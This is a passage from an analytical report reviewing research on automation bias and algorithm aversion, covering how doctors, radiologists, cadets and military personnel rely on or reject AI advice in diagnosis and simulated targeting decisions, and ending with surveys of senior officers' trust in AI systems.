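In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories for how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions from what was presented as an AI system. The system suggested the right category for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and a wrong one for 12 of the remaining 40. The table combines the study's results with the group sizes from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

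| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these images wrong. The figures may not hold in a hospital, because no patient's treatment depended on the answers and the system was wrong far more often than real ones. Dratsch and colleagues also had no unaided readings for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have misjudged on their own.

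People may over-rely on human advice as well as on machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether it came from an AI system or a human expert. A confident intelligence officer might therefore mislead a commander just as easily as software could. The main difference is that software can produce more recommendations and repeat the same mistake across all of them.

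Sánchez also describes a modern example of omission errors, in which ten British breast-screening specialists read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. In ordinary use, the benefits can outweigh such losses. A Swedish trial with about 106,000 women found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and the AI cut the reading workload by 44 per cent.

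### Why people rely too much

Accepting a tool's advice saves the effort of checking it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the human preference for mental shortcuts a strong predictor of automation bias. People also defer more when an answer is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. An analyst would therefore be more tempted to accept a score based on a man's phone records without checking it than a box drawn around a launcher in an image.

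People also have limited attention, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that they monitor automation poorly when they have other tasks to do by hand, as Skitka's students did with the joystick. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes people who opened information that contradicted the computer and still made the error, an effect researchers call "looking but not seeing".

People may also feel that the machine has taken over part of their responsibility. Among Skitka's students who had the aid, those who felt they could hand responsibility to it made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. The students were asked about responsibility after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour in hindsight.

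People learn to trust a system that is usually right. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and two colleagues, volunteers flew a simulated aircraft while watching for failures in an automated engine monitor. They caught about a third of the failures when the monitor's reliability stayed constant, compared with about four-fifths when it kept switching between high and low. Constant reliability seems to have led them to check the monitor less.

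People can rely on a system in this way without thinking highly of it. Skitka's students thought that the aid announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent, and they still followed most of its wrong instructions. According to a 2021 slide presentation for the US National Academies, trust, which is an attitude, often correlates only weakly with dependence, which is a behaviour. An officer could sincerely say in a survey that the software is unreliable and then approve whatever it recommends.

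Prolonged reliance on AI may also weaken the skill needed to catch its errors. Sánchez cites a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who used AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, they found growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before they started using it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study covered only the three months before and after the change and had no control group, so a different mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

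### Why rare errors are harder to catch

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation makes people more prone to automation bias, so a doctor is less able to catch the error when the system fails. A reviewer who finds a mistake in every tenth recommendation is regularly reminded to look carefully. If only one in a thousand is wrong, the reviewer may find nothing for weeks and start to think checking is a waste of time. The remaining errors may also be harder to see, because engineers tend to fix the obvious ones first.

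Greater reliability can therefore help or harm, depending on how quickly the reviewer's vigilance falls. The invented figures below illustrate this for 1,000 recommendations.

| System reliability | Wrong recommendations | Share the reviewer misses | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| 95% | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| 99% | 10 | 80% | 8 |

In this example, improving the software from 90 to 95 per cent accuracy lets more errors through, because the reviewer's vigilance falls faster than the number of errors. At 99 per cent, fewer errors get through than at 90 per cent, but almost all of the safety comes from the software, and the reviewer catches only two errors in 1,000 recommendations. A headquarters that described this reviewer as its main safeguard would be mistaken. If it responded to the better software by approving five times as many targets, 40 errors would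 get through instead of 20.

### Algorithm aversion and what tips the balance

People can also reject advice that they ought to take. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey popularised the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015 with five experiments in which people chose whether to stake a payment on an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. People who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, and therefore errors, were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen it do better than the human.

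In later experiments, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A commander who can edit a target list may likewise feel more comfortable with it, whether or not the edits correct any errors.

Seeing a system make an error seems to be one of the main reasons people become averse to using it. Dietvorst's participants learned how far off the forecasts had been, whereas a person who follows a wrong alarm may never find out. Frequent false alarms also lead people to ignore a system or turn it off, which the National Academies slides call "cry wolf". A unit that never hears about its software's mistakes could therefore over-rely on it, while a unit that has just suffered from one could become averse to the same software.

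The experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study resisted wrong suggestions better than the novices did, probably because they could see more in the images for themselves. But experts may also reject good advice. In experiments that Jennifer Logg and colleagues published in 2019, national security professionals who made forecasts regularly gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

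Heavy workload generally makes over-reliance more likely because it leaves less attention for checking. The effect of high stakes is less clear. Most laboratory errors have no consequences for the participant, which could make people careless, and a doctor or officer might take more care when a life depends on the answer. But high stakes can also make people afraid to overrule a system that might prove right. Few of the civilian experiments varied the stakes enough to show which effect is stronger.

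### Doctors using language models

Trials with language models have found both kinds of failing. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. They scored a median of 76 per cent with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, but GPT-4 scored 92 per cent on its own. Some doctors may have dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impression, though poor questions to the model could also explain the gap. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a newer trial by Everett and colleagues, in which AI improved diagnosis whether doctors consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but doctors working with AI still did not reliably beat the AI alone.

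*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, which about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Those doctors scored an average of 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment.

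That gap probably understates the harm per error, because the score also includes the three cases without errors. If performance on those three cases was unaffected, the gap on the three with errors was about 28 points. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin disease, then saw a language model's answer and sources and could change their minds. The model gave ordinary advice, some of which happened to be wrong. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

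By that count, the doctors went from right to wrong only 3 per cent of the time. That figure measures how often harm occurs with this particular model, but in most of those 736 decisions the doctor could not make this error, because the model was right or the doctor was already wrong. In the 48 decisions where the doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer 17 times, or 35 per cent. This higher rate measures how well the human check works when it is needed.

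*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent, while right advice corrected an error in 29. The 560 assessments again include all those in which the advice was right, so the 7 per cent figure can't be compared with Dratsch's much larger drop.

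Some evidence from real clinics also suggests that doctors do not simply copy what they read. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared specialists' notes on patients who had or had not used a chatbot before the visit. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart. This suggests that the specialists kept their own judgement, but the researchers did not plant errors, so the study does not show how many the specialists would have caught.

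All the models in these trials are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. The results from trials with planted errors are still relevant because they measure how people respond to wrong advice. If anything, better models would give doctors less practice at spotting errors.

### Which remedies have worked

Training has had modest success at best. In the experiment with pairs, Skitka explained both kinds of automation error to some students. They followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions, compared with 64 per cent for students given ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor displaying "Verify" beside each one made a reliable difference. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* also lists training that exposes people to system failures among the remedies that have had little success so far.

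Holding people accountable has produced mixed results. In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and a colleague, students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. But Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. A commander's legal responsibility for a strike may therefore do little to improve how well they check the tool's advice unless they feel that responsibility while using it.

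Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier research, reports that this reduces over-reliance. Some remains, however. Chanda's doctors all wrote down their own answers first, yet they still abandoned a third of the right ones when the model gave a different answer. The method is also awkward in targeting, because the software often supplies the name or location in the first place. A headquarters could still show an analyst the image without the label and ask what it contains.

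A recent trial with 72 doctors supports displaying uncertainty. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) again planted errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors, though the true effect could plausibly be from about 1 to 14 points. Qazi and colleagues did not test the two parts separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the traffic light. A military version would need rating models that draw on independent evidence, just as two reports from one drone flight should not count as two sources.

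Explanations do not reliably prevent over-reliance on AI advice. AI Consilium cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Trusting the Tool* offers a plausible reason for the mixed findings: explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easy to check, but can otherwise increase it.

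Chanda's results fit this pattern. When the model was wrong and the doctor was right, doctors who thought that none of the cited sources supported the model's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a source did support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. These counts are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. But a targeting screen that lists three intelligence reports beside a wrong nomination could have the same effect, particularly if the reports are real but don't quite support the nomination.

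### What carries over to combat

The mechanisms should carry over to officers, who have the same limits on attention as doctors. The size of the effect is much less certain and will depend on the task. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most where it points to something a doctor can easily inspect, such as a spot on an image, and helps less where it offers a whole diagnosis. On that view, a detector that outlines vehicles resembles breast screening, and a system that labels a person as a fighter resembles open-ended diagnosis. The Swedish results would then support using the vehicle detector but provide little evidence about the system that labels people.

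In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not change how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, but the resulting errors were larger under time pressure. The researchers relied on simple descriptive figures because they had to discard some data. The experimenters also imposed the time pressure, whereas an officer may have to choose between checking for longer and responding to an incoming missile in time.

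Doctors also get better feedback than officers do. A cancer that a radiologist misses may appear at the next screening, and a biopsy can prove a suspicion wrong. After an air strike, the force may have no one on the ground to establish who died, and may record a misidentified civilian as a fighter. Officers would then see an apparently perfect record and learn to trust the system more. They would also have little chance to develop the aversion that comes from seeing an algorithm fail.

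Hospital trials and tests with randomly placed errors cannot show how well officers would cope with enemy deception, because neither includes an opponent trying to fool the system. An armed group that learns what the software looks for can build decoys, swap phones or park a launcher beside a school bus. The group might fool the system many times in one afternoon after months of correct results, so an officer who had sensibly matched trust to that record would be unprepared.

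## Experiments with cadets and soldiers

Experiments on military tasks are much rarer than experiments in cockpits and clinics. In the military experiments, cadets and serving personnel have mostly kept to their own judgement or preferred a human adviser. But in one experiment with civilians, random advice on whether to kill someone swayed most participants. These results may not conflict, because the tasks differ so much.

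### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

The largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested whether 9,000 adults could tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's. It surveyed about 1,000 people in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants learned to identify each side's aircraft by the taper of the wing, the shape of the wingtip and the shape of the tail. They practised on five clear pictures, with feedback after each one, and then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten test pictures. Every test aircraft was partly hidden, and in the harder rounds one of the three features could be missing altogether.

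After most of a participant's answers, an adviser gave an opinion, and the participant could keep the answer or change it. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and the researchers described it as either extensively tested and trained for the job or still being tested. Because they decided at random whether the advice would be right, the algorithm was right about half the time under either description.

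Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the algorithm, a harder picture raised that rate by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the algorithm as "extensively tested" raised it by less than two. Skill made a larger difference. People who had got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for people with a perfect practice score. But people followed a well-tested human analyst about 24 per cent of the time, however well they had done in practice.

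The curve in the paper's title relates these changes to what people knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's background in AI using two quiz questions, how much the person had heard or read about AI, and their experience with programming and AI applications. People with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with middling scores and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. In their view, beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and experts know when to check it.

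The averages fit that account, but the curve counts every changed answer, whether the change was for better or worse. The experts' 16 per cent could mean that they rejected bad advice or advice of all kinds. A supplementary result bears more directly on calibrated trust, because it shows that among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that led to the right answer rose from about half to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

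The expert end of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. Horowitz and Kahn measured what participants already knew and taught them nothing, so the experts may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as a liking for visual puzzles.

### The same task at West Point

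In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy. All were taking a required course in international relations, so the invitation reached future officers in every field of study, though only 45 per cent of those invited finished the survey. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

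The researchers measured responses to wrong advice using only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could confirm the right answer from the picture.

| | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft identified correctly in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Answers changed after any advice | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to the algorithm's wrong answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
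| Switched to the algorithm's wrong answer, as a share of rounds in which it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the algorithm was right, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two sets of figures for wrong advice describe the same behaviour. The lower ones, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, also count the rounds in which the algorithm was right and could not mislead anyone, so, as in the skin-disease trial, the higher ones are the better guide to how well a human check works. By either measure, the cadets made this error less than half as often as the civilians. (For changes of any kind, another part of the paper gives 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for civilians. It does not explain why these are lower than 14 and 23, but the cadets come out well below the civilians in both pairs.)

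The adjusted estimate accounts for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and attitudes towards AI. The cadets' true rate probably lies between 4 and 12 per cent and the civilians' between 15 and 21 per cent, so the margins of error do not overlap. But the cadets' result is based on only 20 errors.

The cadets were also much better at the task. The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, which is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. The gap between cadets and civilians remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, which partly addresses this problem. However, five practice pictures measure skill only crudely, so the adjustment may have missed some of the difference in skill.

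Other differences between the groups are harder to control for. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets three years later, when far more people had used a chatbot and seen it make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising a wing shape does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of the first answer, but less obviously true of the decision to accept an algorithm's correction. The civilians also came from nine countries, while the cadets all came from one American institution. The cadets' course director had invited them and offered a little course credit, so they may have tried harder.

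The totals raise a doubt about the last row of the table, which appears to show strong algorithm aversion in both groups. The paper concludes from it that participants were far more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice. The paper says it kept only the rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer, and it counts 516 such rounds for the cadets. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, 44 per cent of them with an AI adviser, would have had only about 519 rounds with AI advice in total, and the algorithm would have contradicted them in about half of those.

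The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the algorithm's answer matched the cadet's. A cadet who correctly recognised an enemy aircraft, got the same answer from the algorithm and kept it would then appear in the table as having rejected good advice. If so, the 44 per cent figure greatly overstates aversion. The near-identical figures for cadets and civilians could also hide a real difference, because the cadets' initial answers were right more often. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

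The cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, but made almost no distinction between a human and an algorithm. The civilians barely reacted to either description. A sensible officer should, like the cadets, give more weight to advice from a well-tested source. In the experiment, though, the description of testing was false, because both advisers were right equally often. If a supplier's assurance is inaccurate, a cadet who relies on it will trust the adviser too much or too little.

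Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI may explain the cadets' better results, but say they cannot prove it. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the findings in its headline, since the researchers did not train one group of cadets and compare it with an untrained group. The cadets did know more about AI, averaging 0.41 on the background index against 0.25 for the civilians. But in the analysis of wrong advice, a person's score on that index had no detectable effect once the researchers controlled for whether the person was a cadet. If knowledge of AI were the main protection, people with higher scores should have made fewer errors, unless the index measured the wrong kind of knowledge.

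Something else about West Point could be responsible, such as selective admission, practice in making decisions under pressure, or familiarity with military aircraft. Horowitz, who worked on both studies, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". An academy could test whether its AI course works by giving the aircraft task to cadets before and after the course, and to similar cadets who had not yet taken it.

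### Approving strikes on a copy of a targeting system

Aircraft recognition is a good test of whether people accept a wrong answer, but it is very different from deciding whether a strike justifies the deaths it may cause. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments that come closer to that decision. They are the experiments behind Shereshevsky's complaint, quoted earlier, that legal scholars assume without evidence that people defer to machines. He, Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa reconstructed the interface and functions of a real AI targeting system. Across the two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel then decided on simulated strikes.

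In the main comparison, participants assessed intelligence from either AI or human analysts, according to the University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*. They were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians. Shereshevsky writes that he and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he calls the work a single study with clear limitations.

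This is the strongest evidence so far that serving personnel do not automatically defer to targeting software. The sample is large, the participants belong to a force that has used such systems in war, and the display resembled one of those systems. The University of Haifa's page cites reports on the war in Gaza as a reason for the research, so the participants may have known about the controversy over AI targeting. That could have made them warier of a system labelled as AI than they would be of a familiar program at work.

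A preference for human analysts does not show how well people check either source. Suppose, in an invented example, that officers receive the same 100 nominations from analysts and from software, and that 20 are wrong. They might approve 80 of the analysts' nominations and 70 of the software's, a clear preference for the analysts. But if the ten extra rejections were all valid targets, the officers would approve the same number of wrong nominations from each source. Whether they were harmfully averse to the algorithm or sensibly cautious depends on how reliable each source was and which strikes they turned down.

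The findings on explanations need the same care. The gap between AI and human sources disappeared when participants received more detailed information about a target. A reader's comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the paper's abstract, describes the paper's figures. According to the comment, the strike scenarios displayed three pieces of source data in the second experiment but not in the first. If the researchers compared the two experiments rather than randomly assigned groups, differences between the participants in each experiment could account for some of the change.

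Besides reporting the gap, the abstract claims that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. That would help a commander who currently sees only a name and a score. But an explanation that makes people more willing to approve strikes is an improvement only if the additional strikes are lawful and well founded. In the experiment on skin disease, a source that appeared to support the language model's wrong answer made doctors more likely to abandon a correct one. Researchers could test for this in targeting by planting errors in the recommendations, showing the supporting data to half the officers, and counting how many wrong strikes each group approved.

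The same reader's comment lists traits associated with approving more strikes: vengefulness towards the adversary, being male, and conservative politics. None of these relates to the quality of the intelligence. An officer who approves an AI nomination may therefore trust the software or may have wanted to strike anyway, and the approval alone doesn't show which.

### Shooting under a written order

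*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each played the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission, and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. The briefing explained that civilians in the area carried weapons, so a weapon alone did not make someone an enemy. The rule of engagement required "positive identification of hostile intent" before opening fire.

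In one set of clips, a stranger in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera and approached a friendly soldier. In another, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Participants aimed with a mouse and clicked to shoot, or let the clip run to its end. Some clips had labels, right or wrong, like those of Athena AI, a commercial product that draws boxes around objects and names them. Dobos and colleagues counted a decision as correct if it followed the order and the law of war, so participants were right to shoot a person who aimed a rifle at friendly troops and to spare a person with a camera.

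The labels, whether right or wrong, made no detectable difference to participants' decisions in either sharp or blurred video. What the person carried often mattered a great deal. In the sharper cabin clips, the published coefficients imply that participants decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29 per cent of the time when the stranger had a camera, so most of them shot someone who posed no threat. In the sharper clips with a gun or a phone, they decided correctly more than 90 per cent of the time with either object.

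Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants trusted their own eyes. A label that correctly identified the camera could have prevented many of the mistaken shots in the camera clips, yet the trainees seem to have given it no weight. This may not have been algorithm aversion, because the experiment included wrong labels as well as right ones, and the researchers had told participants that the labels might be wrong. If the two were about equally common, a label carried little information, and ignoring it was reasonable. The mistaken shots would then reflect the trainees' perception or their readiness to shoot, rather than their attitude to the software.

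The experiment could also have missed a modest effect. Its estimates are imprecise because the 81 participants made 972 decisions in total, divided between two sets of clips and two levels of picture quality. In the sharper cabin clips, the results are consistent with a correct label moving a fifty-fifty decision by roughly ten percentage points in either direction, which would matter to a weapon crew that makes such decisions every week.

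The warning is a plausible reason why the labels had no effect. Dobos and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it, which would have required a group that received no warning. Another group that first saw a hundred correct labels would have been more like a crew that has used the software for months.

### Random advice on whether to kill

The main contrary evidence comes from civilians deciding on simulated drone strikes. Holbrook, Holman and Clingo (2024) ran two experiments for *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, with 135 people in the first and 423 in the second, according to the Houston Herald. According to The Engineer's *Study shows alarming level of trust in AI*, participants briefly saw eight photographs of targets, each marked as friend or foe, and then had to decide quickly whether to attack each one. An AI adviser gave a second opinion,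 and participants could then change their minds. They knew that its advice could be wrong, but not that it was random.

About two-thirds of the participants let the advice influence their decisions. *Study*, UC Merced's own account, reports that first choices were right about 70 per cent of the time and final choices about 50 per cent. If two-thirds of the participants had adopted every random recommendation and the rest had ignored them all, about 57 per cent of final choices would have been right. The reported fall therefore implies a great deal of deference.

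To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by a drone strike, and urged them not to kill innocent people by mistake. Interviews afterwards suggested that the participants had cared about getting the answers right, so indifference to an artificial task does not fully explain their deference.

Holbrook and colleagues were mainly interested in the adviser's appearance. In the first experiment, a robot in the room had no more influence than the same robot on a screen. In the second, people trusted a more humanlike virtual robot modestly more than a less humanlike one. Most targeting software displays a map with boxes on it, so these comparisons matter less for a headquarters than the finding that people deferred to every version.

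### Why the results differ

| Participants | Decision | Could they check the advice? | What they knew about the adviser | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 adults | Friendly or enemy aircraft | Yes in easier rounds, only partly in harder ones | "Extensively tested" or still in testing | Changed 23% of answers |
| 236 West Point cadets | Friendly or enemy aircraft | Yes in easier rounds, only partly in harder ones | "Extensively tested" or still in testing | Changed 14% of answers |
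| 2,015 Israeli personnel | Approve or reject a strike | Only against the information supplied | AI or human analysts | Preferred human analysts; no gap with more detail |
| 81 Australian trainee officers | Shoot or hold fire | Yes, on video | Labels could be wrong | No detectable effect |
| 558 civilians | Attack or spare a target | Only against memory | AI could be wrong | About two-thirds swayed |

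The Australian trainees probably differed from the civilians in the drone experiment largely because they could check the advice. The trainees were looking at the person they might shoot while the label was on the screen. The civilians could compare the adviser's opinion only with a fading memory of eight photographs. This matches the finding in medicine that people defer more when an answer is harder to check.

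Targeting software produces both kinds of advice. A box around a missile launcher resembles the Australian labels, and a score based on a man's phone records resembles the drone task. An army that tested its officers only on the first kind could overestimate how well they would handle the second.

Both the Australian trainees and Holbrook's civilians had heard that the AI could be wrong, but only the civilians followed it, so warnings alone do not explain the pattern. A warning may mainly help people who have another way to decide.

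The evidence on stakes is also mixed. The Israeli personnel became more reluctant to rely on AI when more civilians were at risk, whereas Holbrook's participants deferred to it even after seeing pictures of civilians and of the destruction left by a drone strike. This may be because an officer in the Israeli task could avoid the expected civilian deaths by rejecting the strike, so doubts about the software and reluctance to kill both favoured rejection. A participant in the drone task who doubted the first answer had no similarly safe choice, because attacking a friend and sparing a foe were both mistakes. In an air-defence post, where failing to fire may mean losing a ship or a city, high stakes could make a crew more likely to act on the software's warning.

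None of the experiments isolates the effect of time. The harder aircraft rounds combined less time with more hidden features, so either could explain a rise in changed answers. The Australian clips lasted about 20 seconds and the drone task required quick decisions, but these tasks differed in too many other ways for a comparison to show much about speed. An experiment could give all officers the same evidence, with 20 seconds per target for one group and ten minutes for another.

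The studies also differ in whether participants were mistaken to change their minds. When two independent sources disagree about a yes-or-no question, and both kinds of error are equally bad, a person does best to follow the source that is right more often. Suppose a participant is right 70 per cent of the time and an adviser 80 per cent. Out of 100 cases, only the participant will be right in 14 and only the adviser in 24, so the adviser will be right in 24 of the 38 disagreements, or 63 per cent. If the adviser is right only half the time, it will be right in just 15 of 50 disagreements, and the participant does better not to follow it.

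Holbrook's participants could not have known that deferring to the AI was a bad policy, because they received no feedback and nobody told them that its advice was random. Their own memory was right only 70 per cent of the time, so a participant who guessed that a purpose-built AI would be right 80 per cent of the time was reasonable to follow it. The experiment shows how readily people assume that an unproven adviser is competent, which is dangerous when a force fields software without measuring its errors. It does not show that the participants would have kept deferring after learning the adviser's true record.

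By the same reasoning, a civilian in the West Point comparison who was right 52 per cent of the time should have followed almost any adviser better than a coin toss, and an algorithm described as extensively tested would seem to be one. A cadet who was right 77 per cent of the time needed a much better adviser to make switching worthwhile. The civilians may therefore have been reasonable to switch more readily, given their weakness at the task, even though they made more errors as a result when the advice was wrong.

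For targeting, the rule must also account for the difference in harm between a wrong strike and a missed one. If a wrong strike is far worse, a reviewer should reject some nominations that are more likely right than wrong. Some of the apparent algorithm aversion in the Israeli results may be the caution that the presumption of civilian status requires. But officers would be applying that caution unevenly if they were less careful with equally uncertain nominations from human analysts.

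Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments committed to an answer before they received the advice. Answering first tends to reduce over-reliance, but it is often impossible in targeting. The aircraft experiments also could not detect omission errors, because participants never had to notice an aircraft that the adviser had failed to mention. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

The aircraft and Australian experiments were also short. The cadets made ten decisions in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australians made 12 decisions. People in the older laboratory studies stopped checking when a system was nearly always right, but nobody in either of these groups had months of experience with such a system. They also had no commander waiting for a quota of targets and no procedure that discouraged rejections. The Air Force's planning experiments put serving battle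 managers under more realistic pressure, but the published results compare the quality of human and machine plans and don't show how often people caught a bad recommendation.

These missing conditions could reconcile the cadets' and soldiers' caution with the reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza. An officer who would question an algorithm in a quiet classroom might approve its nominations quickly at the end of a long shift, after hundreds of apparently correct ones, under orders to keep up the pace. Kahn and colleagues propose experiments with teams to test whether standing procedures cause people to trust software too much. Such a study could give several headquarters staffs the same few hundred nominations over a full shift, including a few planted errors, and require only some of the staffs to meet a quota. Comparing how many planted errors the staffs approved with and without a quota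 would show how much of the deference came from the orders rather than the officers themselves.

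## What officers say makes them trust a system

In the experiments with cadets and soldiers, researchers watched what people did with advice. Other studies asked officers how far they trust AI, and the answers are harder to use because "trust" can mean at least three things: willingness to field a system, willingness to follow a particular recommendation, or confidence that nobody will blame an officer for agreeing with the software. A colonel may want the army to adopt a targeting system but be unwilling to follow its recommendation to strike a house, or may approve the strike despite doubts, expecting no blame. The surveys mostly measure willingness to field a system, whereas the accounts of hurried approval in Gaza concern individual recommendations.

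### Surveys of senior officers

Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, ran two survey experiments in October 2023 with officers attending the Army and Naval War Colleges. The American military draws its future generals and admirals from this group. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023) describes the simpler experiment. Each officer read one of five scenarios. Four combined a level of decision (battlefield tactics or overall strategy) with an overseer (a human or a machine), and the fifth specified neither. The officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from one to five.

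Compared with the group that read the unspecified scenario, trust was 18.8 per cent lower when AI made strategic decisions under machine oversight, and 10.5 per cent lower when a human oversaw them. Support held up best for what Lushenko calls "minotaur" warfare, in which a machine directs people in combat. Officers supported this more than they trusted it. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, he said that senior officers "have been enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust", because their superiors describe AI as game-changing. That may be right, but an officer can also sensibly support a system with known faults if the alternative is worse, or if adopting it is the only way to get the faults fixed.

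The more detailed experiment, which Lushenko published as *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), used a conjoint design, in which a researcher randomly varies many features of an imaginary product and works out how much each one affects people's ratings. Nearly 100 officers each rated nine imaginary systems, giving more than 800 ratings. The systems differed in platform, purpose, precision, human control, civilian casualties, soldiers saved, contribution to the mission, regulation, and which other country used them. On the scale below, 0 means strong distrust, 0.5 is neutral, and 1 means strong trust.

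| Feature of the system | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Control shared between human and machine | 0.68 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| Used to collect intelligence | 0.68 |
| High contribution to the mission | 0.67 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| US regulation | 0.66 |
| Fewest soldiers saved | 0.58 |
| Most civilian casualties | 0.47 |

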